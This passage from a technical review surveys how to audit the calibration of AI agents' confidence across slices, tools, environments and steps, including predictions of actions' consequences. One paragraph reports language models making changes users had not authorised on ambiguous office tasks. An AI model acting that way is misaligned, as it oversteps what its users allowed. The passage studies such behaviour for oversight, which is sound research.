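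The earlier example of reading and deleting files shows how it works, treating each prediction as its own prompt. If the features are the two action types, the product averages 0.15² = 0.0225 for two deletions or two reads, and is zero for a read and a deletion because they share no feature. Half of all pairs have the same type, so the statistic averages 0.01125. If the only feature is the confidence level, which is 0.8 for every prediction, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and the statistic averages zero.

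The test leaves out pairs of answers to the same prompt because they often share a mistake, which would make their products positive even for a calibrated model. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the test subtracts the mean from each aⱼ, then 1,999 times multiplies each result by a random number and recomputes the statistic.

Dey and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to show how the choice of features affects the result. Each simulated prompt had a base rate of 0.35 or 0.65 and belonged to one of two subgroups. In some runs, the confidence equalled the base rate, but the true rate was above the base rate in one subgroup and below it by the same amount in the other. In other runs, the confidence was too extreme (about 0.29 or 0.71) for both subgroups. The table gives the share of 2,000 runs, each with 500 prompts, in which each of three versions of the test reported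 an error.

| Planted error | Features: confidence and subgroup | Features: confidence only | Features: subgroup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Opposite errors of 0.05 in the subgroups | 44.5% | 5.4% | 65.4% |
| Opposite errors of 0.10 in the subgroups | 97.4% | 4.6% | 99.8% |
| Confidence too extreme | 55.8% | 67.7% | 5.4% |

Each test should give a false alarm in about 5% of runs. The test with only confidence as a feature detected the subgroup errors no more often than that, even with 2,000 prompts and opposite errors of 0.35. The test with both features detected every kind of error, but less often than a test aimed at that kind. A negative result is therefore evidence only about errors that depend on the features in the test. An agent could pass an audit that uses action types as features even if all its errors depended on whether a folder was synchronised.

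In a related audit of confidence in answers, Dey and colleagues fitted decision trees to one set of prompts and tested the leaves on another. One leaf contained answers longer than 1,018 tokens. On a third set of prompts, this rule selected 510 answers. Their mean confidence was 0.916, but only 1.2% were right. The researchers inspected 20 long answers and found that all had reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a final result. Of the 510 answers, 498 were exactly 1,024 tokens long.

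"Long answers" would therefore have been a poor name for this slice, although the statistical result was sound. If a developer raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the likely failures would still be answers cut off by the limit, but they might no longer include every answer over 1,018 tokens.

### Whether people name slices correctly

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw the right conclusion from a discovered slice. The researchers trained an 18-layer network to detect objects in everyday photos and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photos of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made sets of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 photos per slice. For each slice, they described a group of photos on which the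 model seemed to do badly and marked the photos that fitted the description.

The researchers then collected up to 40 photos matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photos of the same object. They found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Average photos, out of 20, that fitted the description |
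|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. For slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, the three people who viewed each slice all gave the same description only 25% of the time, and gave three different descriptions 30% of the time.

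Descriptions that fitted more of the slice were no more likely to be correct. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms search for high error, so they can pick out the photos the model gets wrong from a group on which it does well overall.

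For example, suppose an agent makes 300 predictions about deletions in log folders, each with confidence 0.95, and 285 are right. A search could return the 15 wrong ones as a slice. "Deletions in log folders" looks like a perfect name for the slice because it describes every item. The slice's confidence gap is +0.95, but the gap for all 300 deletions is zero.

Testing on new data may not reveal this mistake. Domino uses the true labels to assign examples to slices, so it can again group the model's failures and leave out similar examples the model got right. The analyst therefore has to measure the gap on all examples that fit the slice's name, selected by a rule that uses only the input.

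The researchers' own check was approximate, because they used CLIP to find candidate photos before checking them by hand. CLIP tends to rank clear views of an object higher. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli photos. The researchers therefore compared each group with photos that CLIP had also selected. The check was also not fully independent of the slices, because the candidates came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched.

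### Collecting every example of a named concept

Checking a slice's name requires finding the examples that fit it, including those the model got right. This is easy if the log records the relevant property, but text often has no such label, and a keyword search misses too many examples. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that searching a set of hotel reviews for "location" returned about 6% of the reviews about location. They raised this to 65% by adding words such as "walk" and "neighborhood", but only after reading many of the reviews.

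SemSlicer is a tool that uses language models to find every text in a data set that matches a concept. The user enters the concept, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, in this case whether the text is related to Muslims. A larger language model can improve the question and answer it for a few examples. A smaller model then uses the question and examples to label every text. Because the labelling doesn't depend on whether the audited model was right, the slice includes texts that model got right as well as texts it got wrong.

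Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 26 slices whose members were already known. Average F1 was 0.63 with a simple question and no examples, and 0.76 with eight examples and a question that a person had edited. Results varied widely, and F1 never exceeded 0.32 for comments that mention men. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

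Even imperfect slices can be good enough for finding weaknesses. The audited models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. Testing on SemSlicer's versions of the slices identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged an eighth, comments about gay people, where performance appeared to be 63.8% but was actually 70.6%.

Labelling mistakes usually make a real weakness look smaller. If 30% of the collected examples don't belong to the slice and have no confidence gap, a true gap of 0.20 will measure as 0.14. The bias can be worse if the labelling model and the audited model make errors on the same examples. For instance, if both miss indirect references to a religion, the collected slice will leave out many of the audited model's failures.

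Slice names written by a language model need the same check. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such descriptions were often nonsensical. To test the slice of deletions in log folders, the analyst would collect every such deletion from tasks that the search didn't use, measure the confidence gap, and compute an interval for it by resampling whole tasks.

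## How agents' confidence varies by tool, environment and step

An auditor can list an agent's tools, environments and steps before looking at any results, and researchers have measured agents' confidence within all three kinds of slice. They mostly measured confidence in an answer or in the success of a whole task. In one experiment, they also measured confidence in single actions and found that an agent can be overconfident about its task and underconfident about its actions at the same step.

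### Search tools and code tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how a search tool and a Python interpreter affect a model's confidence in its answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt that let it call the tool, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

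| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use | Accuracy, no tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
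| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results inflate the model's confidence because they are noisy and ambiguous, while running code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake.

Each row compares the same questions, so a different mix of questions can't explain the changes within a row. The contrast between the two tools is weaker evidence because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The subject could therefore explain the difference as well as the tool could. The model's confidence on mathematics was also about 0.97 without tools, so code could raise it only slightly. A fairer test would give the model both tools on the same questions.

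The results for prompted tool use also complicate the explanation. When the model used code, it became less confident in its wrong answers even though its accuracy fell on all three sets of mathematics problems. Failed attempts to run code may have lowered its confidence.

Mean confidence on wrong answers is also a limited measure, because a reviewer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. A tool that lowered confidence equally on right and wrong answers would score well on this measure but wouldn't help the reviewer tell them apart. Even after training with code, the model's mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.87 to 0.89.

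Training can reduce at least some of the overconfidence that comes with search. Xuan and colleagues retrained search agents with a reward that depended on both whether the answer was right and the stated confidence. Their preferred reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome, but it gives 0 to both right and wrong answers stated with confidence 0. Retraining reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, relative to the baselines.

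An older study, *SMARTCAL* (Shen, Zhu and Chen, 2024), asked ChatGPT models and Llama 3 how confident they were in the tool they had selected at each step. On one set of factual questions, the models misused tools in over 20% of steps, and more than 90% of their stated confidences were in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. But the study measured the accuracy of the answers rather than of the tool choices. A model can choose the right tool and still answer wrongly, so the 90% figure overstates how often the models were wrong about tools.

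### The same score in different environments

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, studied confidence that a whole task will succeed. They tested five language models on four sets of tasks that require several tool calls. Three sets come from τ²-bench, where the agent helps a simulated customer in retail, airline or telecom service, and the fourth comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). AUROC here measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones.

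One of their scores multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the agent's first action. For Qwen3.5-9B, this score had an AUROC of 0.56 in retail and 0.23 in telecom. In telecom, higher scores therefore indicated failure, and a reviewer who checked only low-scoring runs would have seen mostly successes.

The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 in each direction for samples of this size. The retail score may therefore be no better than chance, but the telecom score is clearly worse than chance. Adjusting the score for action length gave nearly the same AUROCs, 0.59 ± 0.11 in retail and 0.23 ± 0.10 in telecom.

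The first action may be the wrong place to measure confidence. On τ²-bench it is usually a message to the customer, and the probability of its wording may do little to predict how the task will end. When Bouchard and Chauhan averaged the score over all actions, AUROC in telecom rose to 0.73. However, no way of combining the actions' scores worked everywhere. For gpt-4o-mini, taking the lowest length-adjusted score in the run gave an AUROC of 0.72 in retail but 0.24 in telecom.

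AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and environment, but the whole interval was below 0.5 in only 21. If none of the scores carried information, about six intervals would fall entirely below 0.5 by chance. This comparison is rough because many combinations use the same runs, but it suggests some of the reversals are real. Fifteen of the 21 were in telecom.

Bouchard and Chauhan also showed each model the record of its run and asked whether the run had succeeded. The table gives the AUROC of the probability that the model assigned to "True".

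| Model | BFCL | Retail | Telecom | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Self-assessment worked well on BFCL for every model and poorly on airline tasks for most of them. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and four of the five models had 10 to 13 runs with the rarer outcome, whether success or failure. Intervals in such small samples typically extend 0.17 in each direction, so an AUROC of 0.40 is compatible with chance, which is 0.5. Success rate doesn't explain the variation between models, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

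How well agreement between repeated runs predicted success also depended on the environment. A second language model judged whether three further attempts reached the same outcome as the original. The share that did had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks. gpt-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and repeated failures can be very consistent.

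*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests that not every model is more confident when it fails telecom tasks than when it succeeds. The study tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, and a score based on average token probability had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.65 in telecom. A close equivalent ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 for the five models Bouchard and Chauhan tested. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of the tasks, so its AUROC depends on very few failures. The two studies also averaged over different text, because Bouchard and Chauhan used only the tokens of the agent's actions and left out its reasoning.

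### Why a correction may not transfer

In a new environment, an agent's confidence can still rank its runs about as well as before, even when its average confidence is far from its actual success rate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) measured agents' stated confidence in task success on several benchmarks. ECE was 0.121 on SimpleQA, which has factual questions, 0.454 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions. AUROC varied much less, from 0.593 to 0.655. The agents probably stayed confident as the questions got harder and their accuracy fell.

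Zhang and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict an agent's success from 48 features of its token probabilities. The features describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and what they look like at the start and end of the run. The table compares predictors trained on the benchmark they are tested on with predictors trained on a different one.

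| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test benchmark | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

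In the last row, the transferred predictor ranked runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its ECE was 16 times as high. It had presumably learned how often agents succeed on MMLU-Pro and predicted a similar rate on HLE, where the questions are much harder. On GPQA, the ranking got worse too. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because a language model judged which runs had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts only 90 to 95% of the time.

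When an agent's confidence is wrong only in its average level, a few labelled runs from the new environment may be enough to correct it. Lin and colleagues tested this on the 300 question-answering runs described earlier. Recalibrating with 25 labelled runs reduced the calibration error of the stated confidence in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 it nearly always did. But more labels did not make the confidence better at separating successes from failures.

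### Calibration at checkpoints

An agent can update its forecast of success as it works. Lin and colleagues ask for a new forecast after each step, which they call a checkpoint, and compare every forecast with the final outcome of the run. They define trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is ordinary ECE with checkpoints in the bins. A run with 50 steps therefore counts ten times as much as a run with five. They also suggest a version that gives each run equal weight.

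TC-ECE pools forecasts from all steps, so errors at different steps can cancel, as they did in the example of reading and deleting files. A stricter standard requires calibration at each step separately, which is multicalibration with the steps as slices.

In the 300 question-answering runs, recalibrating all the forecasts together reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence late in the runs almost unchanged.

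Reporting the worst step's ECE didn't expose the problem either. Lin and colleagues left out steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints, which removed steps five and six, where the gaps were largest. Among the remaining steps, the worst ECE was 2.3 times the pooled value. This is weak evidence of uneven calibration, because the worst of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and even a simulated forecaster with perfect calibration at every step had a median ratio of 2.2.

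The signed confidence gap was more informative. It averaged −0.096 over the early checkpoints and +0.286 over the late ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.248 to 0.505. The gap needs no bins, so the auditor can report it even for steps that few runs reach.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher success rate than the original model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same questions (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but it was worse calibrated. Its pooled calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B, and it was overconfident at every step. Its overconfidence grew from +0.245 at early steps to +0.608 at late steps, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

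### Runs of up to 50 steps

To study longer runs, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that it would complete the task. An action counted as right if it did not increase the number of steps an expert planner would need to finish. Runs could last at most 50 steps and averaged 33.5 with Qwen3.5-9B and 38.3 with Llama 3.1 8B.

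| Confidence gap | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, first ten steps | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Task success, last ten steps | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Current action, early steps | −0.225 | −0.107 |
| Current action, late steps | −0.311 | −0.133 |

Both models became far more overconfident about completing the task but remained underconfident in each action. An auditor who measured only one kind of confidence would misjudge whether the other was too high or too low.

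The late gaps arise partly because successful agents tend to finish early, so most runs that reach step 41 are going to fail. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16.3 steps and succeeded 96.7% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46.1 steps and 13.5% on the hardest. A calibrated agent would lower its forecast as its steps ran out, but these agents didn't lower theirs nearly enough.

The step number predicted whether a run would succeed better than the agents' own forecasts did. A simple model given only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's. The agents' forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama tended to be more confident at checkpoints in runs that later failed. The step number was much less useful on the question-answering runs, which mostly ended after three steps.

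Recalibration reduced Llama's pooled error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by making its forecasts almost identical, which left them useless for choosing which runs to check. At 11% of checkpoints, the run went on to succeed. A constant forecast of 0.11 would therefore have a Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098, the same as the recalibrated forecasts.

Confidence in actions apparently gave little warning of mistakes either. When Llama made its first error, typically a fifth of the way through a run, its mean confidence in that action was 0.844. About 96% of its actions were right, and it was underconfident by 0.11 to 0.13, so its average confidence across all actions must also have been around 0.84.

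### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's step confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole run will succeed, even if the agent is calibrated about each step. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps and both must succeed. If both succeed when the coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails, a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, 0.5 is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

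For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product is right only if ρ is zero. For longer runs, the correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. Step calibration doesn't supply those chances, because it is measured over all cases where the agent reports a given confidence, including those where an earlier step failed.

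In ALFWorld, errors tended to occur in the same runs, so multiplying the average accuracy of each step underestimated the share of runs without an error. For Qwen3.5-9B, this method predicted that 49.0% of runs would reach step 20 without an error, but 62.2% did. By step 50, the prediction was 13.9% and the true share was 27.4%.

When an agent is overconfident at each step, multiplying its stated confidences can overstate the chance that every step succeeds by an even larger amount. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 for each of four independent steps but is right 70% of the time. It is overconfident by 0.20 at each step. The product of its confidences is 0.66, but the true chance of four successes is 0.24, so the gap grows to 0.42. Lin and colleagues saw this when a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for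 whole chains when the confidences were multiplied. In the one condition where errors were correlated, the compounded overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the correlation.

These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run. Real agents can sometimes recover, so the product may be wrong for that reason too. In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs with an error, the agents got back to where they had been before the first error, as measured by the planner's distance to the goal. But they completed the task in only 8 to 10% of those runs, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents had used up recovering.

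### Predicted consequences

None of these measurements tests an agent's confidence in what an action will do. The closest is the action confidence in ALFWorld, which is about whether an action is a good choice. An agent might correctly predict that opening a drawer will reveal a spoon and still be wrong to open it, because the task requires a knife.

The studies of consequence prediction discussed earlier, by contrast, report accuracy without the matching mean confidence. MLE-World separates its results by stage of work, while Qwen-AgentWorld's accuracy figures combine all kinds of command. None of the studies discussed here reports confidence in predicted consequences by action type.

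Bouchard and Chauhan recommend experiments that label each step, so that confidence can be evaluated by action type and tool family. Researchers have yet to run such experiments on predicted consequences, and results about task success are a poor substitute. In ALFWorld, two kinds of confidence from the same agent at the same steps were wrong in opposite directions, so confidence in predicted consequences could differ from both.

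## Auditing an agent's predictions of what its actions will do

An auditor can combine the methods described so far to check an agent's confidence in its predictions of what its actions will do. The audit would have six steps, each with a precedent, though nobody appears to have run all six on such predictions. The last column of the table shows what is still a proposal.

| Step | Precedent | Proposed extension |
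|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each prediction and its confidence before the action | Predicted output of machine-learning programs | Database records, messages and other actions |
| 2. Compare predicted and observed changes | Enterprise software, without confidence | Pairing each comparison with a confidence |
| 3. Declare slices | Confidence in task success by environment and step | Confidence gaps by action type, reversibility and crossings |
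| 4. Search some of the tasks for further slices | Images, text and patient records | Confident errors about consequences |
| 5. Test every slice on tasks held back | Medical predictions | Predictions grouped by an agent's tasks |
| 6. Correct the confidence, ask more often or withdraw the action | Corrected confidence in answers; a gate for program output | Separate rules for separate slices of actions |

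### Recording the prediction

The agent has to make a prediction that a program can check later. A good prediction lists each expected change (the table, record, field, old value and new value) and states that nothing else will change. "The ticket will be closed" is too vague if closing a ticket also changes other records.

The log also needs the confidence, the action and its arguments, the model and prompt versions, and everything the agent could see at that moment. The formal model of agents by Oh and colleagues separates the conversation history, which the agent sees in full, from the system's database, which it sees only through tool calls. A review rule can use database facts that the agent never saw, but only if the review system can look them up before the action runs.

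The agent must state its confidence before it sees any result. Bouchard and Chauhan took a similar precaution when they asked models whether a run had succeeded. They cut the transcript at the agent's final action, so that a customer's later confirmation couldn't influence the answer.

Some confidences will be missing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a study of confidence in task success, counts a missing or unreadable number as 0.5. In an audit, this would hide overconfidence. If a slice has an accuracy of 0.85 and a mean confidence of 0.96, replacing a random tenth of the confidences with 0.5 shrinks the gap from 0.11 to 0.064. Marking these confidences as missing and sending the predictions to review is safer, much as Ko and colleagues actually run a program when its confidence is missing.

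### Comparing predicted and observed changes

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It saves the database before and after each task and computes which records the agent added, deleted or changed. Any change that is neither expected nor confined to a list of ignored fields, such as the time of the last update, counts as a side effect, and the task fails. An auditor could label a consequence prediction the same way, by saving the database before and after each action and using the agent's predicted changes as the expected ones.

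*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three language models could predict the database changes caused by sequences of one to five actions in ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The system had 55 active workflows that automatically changed further records. A predicted change counted as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all matched the system's audit log.

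The main score was the number of changes in both the prediction and the log, divided by the number in either. If a model predicts three changes, the system makes four, and two of them match, the score is 2/5, or 40%. The average was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 5 to 9% of predictions matched the log completely. The models did not receive the initial state, which probably lowered the scores, and newer models may do better. The study did not record confidence, so it can't show whether the models had low confidence in their wrong predictions.

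A partial match, such as an overlap of 0.4 between the predicted and actual changes, can't be used to score a probability, because the prediction has to be either right or wrong. One solution is to give each predicted change its own confidence and label it right or wrong. The agent then also needs to give a confidence that nothing else will change, or it could score well by predicting one obvious change and omitting the rest. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted far too few changes.

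The other solution is to count the whole prediction as right if it gets every important field right. The auditor has to list these fields before seeing any outcomes. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a single update produced 88 logged changes in four tables, and few users would care about all of them.

**Delayed effects.** In another of their examples, an agent assigns equipment to a user who already has three items. One workflow lowers the user's security clearance because of the fourth item, and a second workflow then removes items that require the old clearance. The agent sees only that the assignment succeeded. Labeling based on the first response would count a prediction of "one new assignment, nothing else" as correct.

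The auditor should therefore fix the observation period in advance, and could use two labels, such as one after a minute and one after a day. A longer period also picks up changes that other people make. To exclude those changes, the auditor can run two copies of the system from the same starting state, one with the action and one without, and count only the differences between the two copies.

**Wrong labels.** Exact matching can reject a good prediction because of its format. Gupta and colleagues list, among other errors, a prediction of "0" where the log has "False". Language models used as judges avoid some of these mistakes but make others. The judge that Ko and colleagues used for terminal output and crash causes agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time.

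Even that much disagreement matters when confidence is high. Suppose the human labels are correct and the judge mislabels 3.3% of both right and wrong predictions. A calibrated slice with a confidence and accuracy of 0.96 would then have a measured accuracy of

0.96 × 0.967 + 0.04 × 0.033 = 0.93,

and would look overconfident by 0.03. The auditor should check a random sample of labels by hand in each slice, including predictions that the judge marked as right.

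The labelling program also needs to be tested. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a generated agent task only if a reference solution passes the task's checker and doing nothing fails it. A separate reviewer then looks for shortcuts and missing requirements, and caught invalid tasks that had passed the first check. An auditor could similarly confirm that the labelling program accepts a known correct prediction and rejects "nothing will change" for an action that changes something.

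### Declaring slices

The simplest way to define an action's type is by the name of the tool the agent calls, as Bouchard and Chauhan do. This treats closing an isolated ticket and closing one with ten linked tickets as the same action, so the auditor may need to divide types further by the call's arguments. Some evidence that type matters for consequence predictions comes from the ServiceNow tests, where the overlap score was above 50% for actions that manage users but poor for those that manage knowledge articles or catalogue items.

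Whether an action is reversible depends on the environment as well as the action. A deleted file can be restored if the system keeps it in a bin for 30 days, but an email to a customer can't be unsent. The auditor can sort actions into those that change nothing, those the system can undo from stored values, and those it can't undo. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an existing benchmark, AgentAbstain, which includes tasks with irreversible actions and tests whether agents withhold those actions when they should.

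Step number is easy to record but hard to interpret, because difficult tasks tend to take more steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs in which longer runs failed more often overall, but less often after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. If an agent looks overconfident after step 20, the auditor should compare early and late steps within the same tasks before attributing the overconfidence to step number.

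Combinations of these properties can matter more than any property alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks, such as forwarding an email or moving a meeting, and recorded every change the user hadn't authorised. When the request was ambiguous, the models should have asked a question before changing anything. They made a change anyway in 10.6% of runs where the target stood alone, but in 76.1% of runs where it belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring series. These figures count unauthorised actions, not wrong predictions, but an auditor of predictions could combine the same two properties.

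Ten action types, five environments, three levels of reversibility and four stages of a task give 600 combinations, so a log of 6,000 predictions would average ten for each. It is better to declare only the combinations that would lead to a different decision.

### Searching trajectories for more slices

Several recent tools look for patterns in agents' trajectories. They work with failed tasks, but an auditor could give them confident wrong predictions instead.

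In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a language model first finds the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed run. People help group the descriptions of these steps into categories, and a model then assigns each failure to a category. For an audit of predicted consequences, the useful step to find is the first confident prediction that turned out wrong, since later errors may follow from it.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a similar search that includes successful runs. A language model summarises every run, proposes recurring patterns, merges them into 15, and checks which runs contain each one. One pattern, abandoning an application's graphical interface for a command line or another tool, appeared in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

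To turn these percentages into a failure rate for runs with this pattern, the auditor needs to know what share of all runs fail. If half of all runs fail, two thirds of the runs with this pattern fail, and if a tenth of all runs fail, 18% of the runs with this pattern do. The agent may also be switching tools because the run is already going wrong, in which case stopping it from switching wouldn't prevent the failure.

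Huang and colleagues test whether an error recurs. For each failure, a language model proposes a cause and the condition that triggers it. The method then builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. If there are at least three siblings, the method attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour when the error recurs in two thirds of them, and to the original task when it recurs in none.

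This verdict is weaker than it sounds because an error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any attempt. If an error occurs at random in 30% of attempts, and the agent gets three attempts at each of three siblings, the error will meet the two-thirds standard 73% of the time. The error would be common, but the proposed condition might have nothing to do with it. An auditor could test whether the condition matters by building matching tasks without it and comparing the error rates.

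The method also groups failures with similar causes and describes each group. A description must fit every failure in its group and exclude the most similar failures outside it. Huang and colleagues obtained 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and agent software. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives.

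Neither test includes correct predictions, so these descriptions need the same check as any other slice name, using a rule based only on information available before the action. Some categories can't become such rules. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action failures. One of its action failures is a runtime error, which nobody can observe until the action runs.

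### A slice of 120 predictions

Suppose an agent manages support tickets and acts without review when its confidence is at least 0.9. The auditor declares 38 slices. A search of the discovery tasks adds two more, including "closing a ticket that has linked tickets". The auditor writes down all 40 rules and the method of analysis before opening the held-out test tasks.

The linked-ticket slice contains 120 predictions, all with confidence close to 0.96, and 102 are right. Its accuracy is 0.85 and its confidence gap is +0.11. At that confidence, we would expect about five errors, but there are 18, and none of them went to review.

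With 40 slices to test, the auditor allows each a 0.05/40 chance of a false alarm, so 3.23 replaces the usual 1.96 in the interval. If the predictions are independent, the interval for the slice's accuracy is

0.85 ± 3.23 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120), or about 0.745 to 0.955.

The mean confidence of 0.96 lies just above this range, so the audit flags the slice as overconfident.

But the 120 predictions may have come from only 30 tasks, with four predictions each. If errors within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, and the interval widens by a factor of √1.9. The table shows the result and the number of tasks needed to restore the flag at the same accuracy.

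| Predictions | Tasks | Correlation within tasks | Interval for accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | None | 0.745 to 0.955 | Yes |
| 120 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.705 to 0.995 | No |
| 212 | 53 | 0.3 | 0.741 to 0.959 | Yes |

About 210 predictions are therefore enough if the measured accuracy is again exactly 0.85. But if 0.85 is the true accuracy, the measured value will be higher about half the time, and the audit will then miss the slice. To have an 80% chance of flagging it, the audit needs about 330 predictions, from 83 tasks.

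The result in the middle row also depends on the interval formula. The normal approximation is poor when accuracy is close to 1. The Wilson interval for the same amount of information is about 0.66 to 0.94, so the flag would remain. An auditor who tries both formulas and reports whichever result they prefer raises the chance of a false alarm, so the choice belongs in the written plan. Resampling whole tasks can also be unreliable with only 30 tasks.

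The wider interval runs from underconfidence of 0.035 to overconfidence of 0.255, so the auditor should list the slice as undecided and say how many tasks are needed to settle it.

### Acting on a flagged slice

The mildest response is to correct the confidence. If the discovery tasks also suggest an accuracy of about 0.85, the auditor can lower the confidence for linked tickets from 0.96 to 0.85, which will send all of these predictions to review. If the slice overlaps with others that need correction, the auditor can use an iterative method like those described under multicalibration. The auditor can check the correction on the held-back tasks only if those tasks weren't used to calculate it.

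Whether review is worthwhile depends on its cost. If checking an action costs r and an unchecked error costs L, a check that catches every error pays for itself when

(1 − accuracy) × L > r.

At the stated confidence of 0.96, a check is worthwhile only if an error would be more than 25 times as bad as the effort of checking. The measured accuracy of 0.85 lowers that threshold to about seven times, so the correction changes the decision for every action between the two thresholds.

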